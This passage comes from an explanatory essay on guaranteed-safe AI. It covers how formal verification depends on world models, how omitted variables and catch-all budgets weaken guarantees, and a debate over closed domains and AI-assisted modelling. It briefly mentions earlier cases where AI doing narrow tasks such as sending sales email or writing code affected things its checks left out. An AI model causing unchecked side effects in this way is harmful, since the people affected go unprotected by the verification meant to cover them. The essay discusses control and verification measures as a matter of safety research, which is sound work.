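This is the budget described earlier, now included in the world model. Its starting value and charges must come from another source, because no proof about water determines them. If *q* is 0.002 and the true effect of each watering on the well is 0.02, the verifier will allow ten times as many waterings as it should. A catch-all variable can therefore make an incomplete model adequate, but only if someone can justify its numbers without knowing what it stands for.

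The model with several state spaces lets an outside reviewer who already has the richer description state exactly what the verifier lacks and which different real situations it treats as the same. This is a reason to have people with different training examine the same world model, but it doesn't help when nobody has the richer description.

### Where the two sides part

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Ammann accepts that the guarantee is about a model, and she doesn't promise complete safety. She thinks the approach is unsuitable for chatbots and less suited to problems that depend on the choices of individual people. Hatfield-Dodds considers formal verification an important part of a wider portfolio, and both want monitoring. One researcher who works on guaranteed safe AI commented that they mostly agree with Hatfield-Dodds's talk. This researcher expects the proofs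 to confine errors to the gap between the model and the world and the gap between the specification and what people want, which is where omitted variables are.

They disagree about how many important tasks are closed enough to model. Ammann names electrical grids, supply chains and research processes, and believes there are more such domains than one might expect. Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters cite closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is important. The earlier cases partly support each side. Sending sales email and writing code are narrow tasks, yet both affected something that the checks left out, so a narrow task isn't necessarily closed. But in each case at least some people knew about the omitted variable, which suggests that a careful team could have listed it.

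A working demonstration would be the best evidence that useful sound overapproximations exist. Hatfield-Dodds, who doubts that they do, wrote that he would love to see one, even if it meant losing a bet. A commenter replied that the 2024 paper was less than a year old and that funded projects were under way. ARIA has since stopped funding the full demonstration, so his doubt hasn't been resolved, but no failed attempt supports it either. A demonstration would also have to run for a long time to show whether effects build up in the omitted variables, because the garden model would have looked excellent for its first few years.

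The sides also disagree about how much AI can help with the modelling. Dickson expects AI to be useful for finding proofs but says that the greatest challenges come earlier, in modelling and specification. If overcoming them requires superintelligent AI, he argues, the help will arrive too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest additions to a model and produce counterexamples that expose gaps, while people keep the final model simple enough to audit. Tegmark's success rates are for proofs, so they don't settle how much AI can help with modelling. There is less evidence on modelling, and older language models had mixed results in suggesting missing variables. An assistant that looks for counterexamples only within a model of water won't discover that the model omits salt, though it might if it also draws on what it has read about soil.

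The hardest of these questions to test is whether a few features would give warning of every catastrophe. A group could choose the features in advance, then check whether any of them would have changed while there was still time to act in past disasters the group hasn't studied. Free memory would partly pass this test in the case of the Spirit rover. It gave a warning, but nobody read it in time, so a feature also needs someone whose job is to watch it.
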